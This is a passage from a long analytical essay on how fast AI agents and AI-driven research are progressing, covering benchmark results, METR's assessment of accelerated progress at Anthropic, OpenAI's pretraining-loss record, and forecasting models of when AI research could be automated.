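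The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were poorly written, and others broke unrelated code or failed to do the main thing the task required. Maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good human work too, so METR also had them review human-written code and adjusted for how often they rejected it. The adjusted rejection rate was still about half.

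These agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt. A human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. For example, if the agents could fix half of the rejected solutions after one round of comments, the maintainers would accept 75%, though the maintainers would also have to write those comments.

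Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some tests in these benchmarks fail correct solutions because they check for one particular approach. This partly offsets the overstatement, but someone still has to find the bad half of an agent's passing code.

### Complete projects for clients

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, the benchmark contains 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $144,000 in total. The projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

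When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, so the record rose from six projects to 38 in about eight months. Part of the gain came from better scaffolding. The newer agents could use the screen, and a separate critic agent reviewed their work and sent it back for revision.

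Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while professionals charged about $600 on average. Since it succeeds less than one time in six, each acceptable project could cost as much as $950, not including the cost of checking which ones are acceptable. That checking is hard to automate. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking bathroom design that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. An AI judge that the testers had tuned on earlier models put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%.

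Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. This weakens the argument from growing time horizons, because if length doesn't predict failure on this kind of work, a longer horizon in software gives little indication of when agents will be able to do that work.

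AI models do much better on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, come from 44 occupations and were written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 48% of cases, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

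The two benchmarks differ mainly in the work they include. GDPval tasks supply the necessary background and usually end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which models produce well. The freelance projects often need specialised programs and careful judgment of how something looks or sounds. A real job tends to include some of both kinds of work, along with background that nobody has written down.

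In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a small research group, but its work is largely reading, analysis and writing on a computer, which should suit these models.

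### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam compares METR's trend with how agents perform for the companies that build them. He takes his figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which concludes that AI has automated parts of AI research without significantly speeding up that research overall.

OpenAI studied tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. It groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, then estimates how often agents finished them without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved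 monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam compares the time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. This puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

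Some of this gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. METR's 80% horizon in September was about three hours, not 26.7, which is still 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Human time may also mean different things in the two datasets. METR times newcomers, who can be many times slower than people who know the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, that difference alone could explain much of the gap. Impossible tasks also make the 80% threshold harder to reach, because if a tenth of the tasks can't be done, an agent has to complete 89% of the others.

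Even if the gap is a full factor of 33, real work would follow the same trend as the benchmark, only a few years later. That gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months each, or 35 months at the older pace of seven.

Far more importantly, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The table uses figures in EconoTimes for a rough check, applying METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates. It assumes that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

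| Estimated horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this estimate, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If the length of task that agents complete with 50% success doubled every five months, it would reach one work year by late 2030. At 80% success, it would reach one work year in August 2030 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but not until 2046 if it doubled every 19 months.

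The 80% row is weaker because both of its horizons are far shorter than any task in the two groups. The 19-month doubling time is probably too pessimistic. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, and people tend to hand over harder jobs as they come to trust a tool. The same success rate could then reflect a more capable agent in October than in March. But the doubling time could instead be too optimistic if researchers have learned which jobs to avoid giving to agents.

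OpenAI's rates also leave out work that an agent finished with some help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save most of the day, but it can't replace the person who makes the correction.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

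Companies now also offer agents to the general public, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. OpenAI's demonstrations for GPT-6 Astra include hunting for an apartment, finding a paediatrician and filling in Form 1040, the US personal income tax return. The tax form is a step towards Patel's test of doing a small firm's taxes. But companies choose their own demonstrations, and one completed form doesn't show how often the agent would get other people's taxes right.

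Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI depend less on inventing capable models than on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators will want evidence that it is reliable.

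A technology can be popular and still barely show up in productivity statistics. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would rise by between 0.1% and 0.9%, which is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but in October 2026 Hong and colleagues still thought AI's economic impact was growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

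Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because agents still fall short when nearly every obstacle to adoption is removed. In the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests, the testers provide the files and software and want the agent to succeed. For much office work, capability currently seems to be a tighter limit than adoption. That could change quickly, and companies might then take years to use agents that are already good enough.

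Forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research first can accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator, and its staff understand the tools unusually well. If that research produces much better models, customers may also have less reorganising to do, because a capable enough agent could fit into a job designed for a person.

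OpenAI's records support the claim that AI companies adopt agents quickly. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher's daily agent use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. But Fortune reported that even at OpenAI, only a few users seemed comfortable running many agents, and most used them more sparingly and hesitantly.

A general AI could exist for years before most businesses used it, so slow adoption alone wouldn't make a forecast of general AI within ten years wrong. But slow adoption could delay the research if AI companies earn too little to keep buying more chips.

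## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

AI speeds up its own development only if the companies that build it produce better models sooner. Saving programmers' time may not be enough, since a company can also be short of chips or good ideas. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly defined tasks whose results are easy to grade.

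### What METR saw and measured

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

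The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, both fitted to predict the actual results as closely as possible. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks.

METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. Mowshowitz reports that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it much less plausible that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump, with progress otherwise no faster than before. With public models alone, one could still argue for that explanation.

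The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark, and its successors score 70% a year later and 90% a year after that. Progress was steady in percentage points. But the last questions that models learn to answer are usually the hardest, so an index may instead measure progress by the odds of a correct answer. The odds rose 2.3-fold in the first year and 3.9-fold in the second, which is 1.6 times as much progress on a logarithmic scale. The same results show either no acceleration or a large one, depending on the measure. The two measures diverge more as scores approach 100%, and METR notes that Anthropic's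 benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another possibility it gives is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 is probably the better estimate for Anthropic.

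METR also drew on evidence it could not publish to reach its overall judgement of "about twice". The team was not unanimous, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would still be about 1.2 times what it was before.

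METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part at first, and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

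After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of notes. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were still too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. On this account, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

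This is a serious alternative because OpenAI's faster trend continued without much help from agents, so the fact that Anthropic's has continued for a year is not good evidence that AI is responsible. METR has other reasons for its 80%, but Anthropic redacted them. More data should help separate the two explanations, because a single change of training method would leave Anthropic's pace at about twice the old one, while help from AI should increase as the models improve.

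*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits METR's graph in several ways and finds a hint of such an increase. A jump at Claude Mythos Preview, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. But the graph has few models and wide error bars, so it can't rule out a constant rate.

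### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says it found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration, but readers can't see the analysis behind this conclusion.

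Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a description of what sped up Anthropic's research would be very useful to a competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As a result, the public has to trust METR on the points that matter most for forecasting.

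Outsiders can check some of the acceleration, because nostalgebraist found the change in late 2025 using only public models and the ordinary index. They can't check the unreleased models' scores, how much of the acceleration is due to AI, or whether there are bottlenecks.

METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. A team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

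Still, METR contradicted the company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

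### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, or two in total. To reach four units with no extra growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast.
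2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of the amount of work. Tripling it therefore takes nine times as much work.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the new pace, researchers need still more help, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold.

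Small changes in the starting figure change the answer a lot. The table applies the first two steps to METR's central estimate and to the two other values it would not find surprising, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace of progress | Required pace for algorithms | Required increase in research work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6-fold |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9-fold |
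| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25-fold |

Cotra points out that the tenfold figure matches informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence. METR's earlier trial supports treating self-reports cautiously, because developers in it believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In May, METR (2026) had also judged an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

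Anthropic's records of its code give a lower figure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Agents can write wordy code, and code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand is probably worth less than the rest.

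Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, a figure Patel dates to August, up from under 1% in February. This rise explains only a small part of a doubling of research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speedup would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead. Claude's share could also rise without saving anyone time, if it mainly leads projects that the company would otherwise have skipped.

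At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day each at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million a year per researcher. dprkay suggests that the real cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of the list price, or $175,000 a year, but that even then spending could double only a few more times. The spending shows that these researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much the agents improved OpenAI's models.

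If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, that is evidence against a common objection to recursive self-improvement. The objection is that extra researchers or AI labour would achieve little because experiments need scarce chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but not a version in which the chip shortage starts to matter a little later. Someone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation has much less reason to reject even the strongest versions.

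### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks get saturated, and companies can train for them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The article includes OpenAI's own results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample from its codebase that the models had not trained on.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

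overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the right token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

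The differences look small, but a small improvement may mean more as a model gets closer to the limit of how well the text can be predicted. Some of the text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

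The acceleration partly reflects how little pretraining had improved before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Over much of that period, the time horizons of OpenAI's models rose from minutes to hours. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. A sevenfold acceleration in the loss is therefore far from a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress.

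Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. The company also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026. It would not explain the steep fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

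We also can't tell from the record what caused that fall, because larger training runs lower the loss and so do better algorithms, whether people or AI invented them. Pachocki says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that an avalanche of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027. If those advances are still to come, people and computing power probably produced most of the improvement so far.

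### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Pachocki's avalanche refers to what has already happened in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In a November essay, Patel argues at length that AI research will go the same way, because it also rewards great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields.

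His example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, published in 2017. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many combinations of known ideas remain untried, a system that tirelessly tests them could make a lot of progress without any deep new theory.

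In an essay Patel quotes, Ord points out that AI is automating proof, which is only one part of mathematics. There is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or find important new fields to study. Patel accepts that progress has mostly been in work that is easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, but argues that this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof that nobody learns from is worth little to them, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody understands why.

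OpenAI's loss record supports Patel on this point. Much of AI research consists of answering a good question that people have already asked, which is how to lower the loss with the same computing power. A model can tell whether it has succeeded by measuring the loss.

However, checking an answer costs much more in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while testing a training method means training a model. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and each costs $10,000 to test. Testing them all would cost $10 million. If the AI could first narrow the list to 100 ideas that included the ten good ones, testing would cost only $1 million. Some methods also work only in large models, as Davidson notes, so even a careful series of small experiments could give the wrong answer about them. Persistence alone therefore achieves less than it does in mathematics,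 and research taste matters more.

Models did badly when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which supports Ord's point, since much of that work is deciding what to ask. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI that can solve famous problems in mathematics is therefore not yet doing the equivalent in AI research. Patel would presumably reply that mathematics looked much the same a year or two before AI began solving many of its problems in quick succession.

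Patel's comparison seems strongest for research that makes existing kinds of models cheaper and better, because the goal is clear and researchers can measure success. It is weaker for abilities such as learning on the job, where people are still working out what to measure. AI could greatly speed up the work on existing kinds of models while people continue to set the direction of research on these less defined abilities.

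## Models that forecast the automation of AI research

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled describes the past year. To predict a date from it, forecasters also need a model of how progress will change. Better AI does more research and so produces better AI sooner, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Forecasters disagree about which effect is stronger.

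### The feedback condition

Suppose AI has taken over all the research at a company that can't get any more chips. The company can still improve its software efficiency, which is the amount of AI capability it gets out of each chip. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. Forecasters use r for the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done doubles.

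Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.7 times as long, or 4.2 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so even at twice the speed, the next doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
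|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months each | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | Over 500 years |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The acceleration would end as software approached the limits of what chips can do. A company with r below 1 could still keep improving its models by buying more chips.

Davidson separates the loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour produces more research if there is enough computing power to run the experiments. The research then produces better AI if good ideas haven't become too hard to find. After reading METR's report, Davidson thinks better AI adds much more labour than previously believed. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude instead that research was yielding more than they had thought, which also strengthens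 the loop.

Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration but is not conclusive. Even without acceleration, automating all AI research would make progress two to three times as fast.

Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more capable AI had to become to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. It forecast AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, entering the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since then into the same model brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that algorithms actually improved by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% that Davidson and Cotra had expected in their models. Over five years, 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold improvement, while 30% compounds to about a fourfold one.

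### How the AI 2027 team got its dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario in *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on wargames, expert feedback and extrapolated trends. They also built a model to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat harder to reach.

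One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached the length the team thought such a coder would need. For each later milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it without AI, and how much AI would speed them up. For example, a step that would take people four years takes six months if AI makes research eight times as fast. Under the team's central settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take about 0.7 times as long as the last, much like the r = 2 case above.

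With those settings, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Lifland suspected the model had flaws nobody had noticed, so his own median was 2030. Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about one outcome in five would be faster.

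The AI Futures Project later found that the model did not account for software research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. In the model, if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency grew twice as fast forever. A bug also exaggerated how much early AI would help. The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, moved the central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller AI speed-up before the superhuman coder arrived. Three other changes added about a year each: new estimates of how time horizons grow, slower growth in chips and staff, and an allowance for the computing power that experiments need.

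### How the AI Futures Model works

1. Each author enters projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years.
2. The model combines the work of people and AI with the computing power available for experiments, and calculates how fast software improves. Multiplying software efficiency by the computing power used for training gives "effective compute", the model's main measure of capability.
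3. In the original version, the model extends METR's 80% time horizon as effective compute grows, until it reaches the length the author thinks an Automated Coder needs. This sets the date of the Automated Coder.
4. As AI takes over coding, the company can implement experiments faster. As AI's research taste improves, the company also learns more from each experiment. Both effects feed back into the second step.
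5. A computer repeats the calculation many times, with values drawn from ranges that the author has chosen. The spread of the resulting dates is the model's forecast.

Once coding is automated, speeding it up further adds little, because the company runs out of computing power for experiments. Research taste then matters most. In his August 2026 settings, Lifland assumes that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. With his December 2025 settings, improvements in taste alone were not enough to keep progress accelerating in the central case, where each doubling took 20% longer than the last, but the doublings got shorter in 38% of the runs.

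The weakest part of the original version was the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, which nobody knows how to estimate. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. Those figures are about ten doublings apart, a difference of more than three years in the forecast at four months per doubling. In April 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, he lowered his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which moved the date about six months earlier.

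### Coding uplift and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives to the time horizon. Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the part of it above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

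The threshold matters much less here than it does with time horizons. If an Automated Coder needed an uplift of 32, as the full model suggests, it would arrive only three and a half months later. Most of the uncertainty moves to the present uplift, which should be easier to measure:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's developer trial; Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |
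| 2 | Kokotajlo's central estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff in April | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also hard to estimate. The estimate from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the two figures are not easily compared. The earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

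The paper also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the paper forecasts that the growth will slow. A company's revenue also depends on how many chips it sets aside for customers, and nobody knows how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the answers first. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project also says that Lifland saw the result of the simple uplift model before setting his own inputs, and that unconscious bias is possible.

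### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for AGI | 2030 for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 for an Automated Coder | Mid-2032 for an Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for an Automated Coder | Mid-2030 for an Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 for an Automated Coder | January 2030 for an Automated Coder |
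| November 2026 | 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher |

The April 2026 change came mainly from METR's revised time horizons and from new models that continued the fast trend. In August, the authors still disagreed more than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, was in between, with a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of January 2050.

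In November, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. An SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's forecast changed by more than the table shows. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The biggest cause was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

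A miss of this size should reduce confidence in the model considerably. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought that an acceleration this large had a 50% chance of happening if the model was wrong. After seeing the acceleration, that person should be only about 42% sure. The model may also have failed in the part its authors had revised most. In December 2025 they greatly reduced how much they expected AI to help before it could do all the coding, and METR's estimate suggests they reduced it too far.

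Alternatively, METR's estimate could be too high. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. That would be much easier to reconcile with the August forecast.

The model is still useful for showing which assumptions produce which dates and for exposing the forecasters' mistakes, but it can't justify much confidence in a particular year. The forecasters could not settle on why it had missed, and described their analysis as highly preliminary.

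They also tried to reconcile the model with the 1.7-fold speed-up by keeping only the simulated futures that matched it. In these, the median date for an SAR was February 2027, three months after the post came out. But a filter like this selects unusual runs. If 4% of 10,000 runs matched, the forecast would rest on 400 runs with extreme settings, and it could be badly wrong if something outside the model caused the speed-up. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

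In the typical surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research give it more support. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

### Simpler extrapolations

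Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
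| Extend Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Use Davidson's toy model, assuming that software progress can accelerate without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation is the most interesting because it gives a date of 2027 without assuming further acceleration. Someone could reject recursive self-improvement entirely and still expect an SAR soon, provided the recent pace continues and the estimate of AI's current taste is right. Most of the methods depend on information from Anthropic or on METR's estimate of its progress, so they are less independent than they look.

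Cotra made a more dramatic projection the day after METR's report came out. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Faster progress would soon bring better AI, which would speed up researchers again. For example, suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its speed doubles each time researchers make what used to be a year's progress. The first such step takes six months, the next takes three, and the total never exceeds twelve months, however many steps follow.

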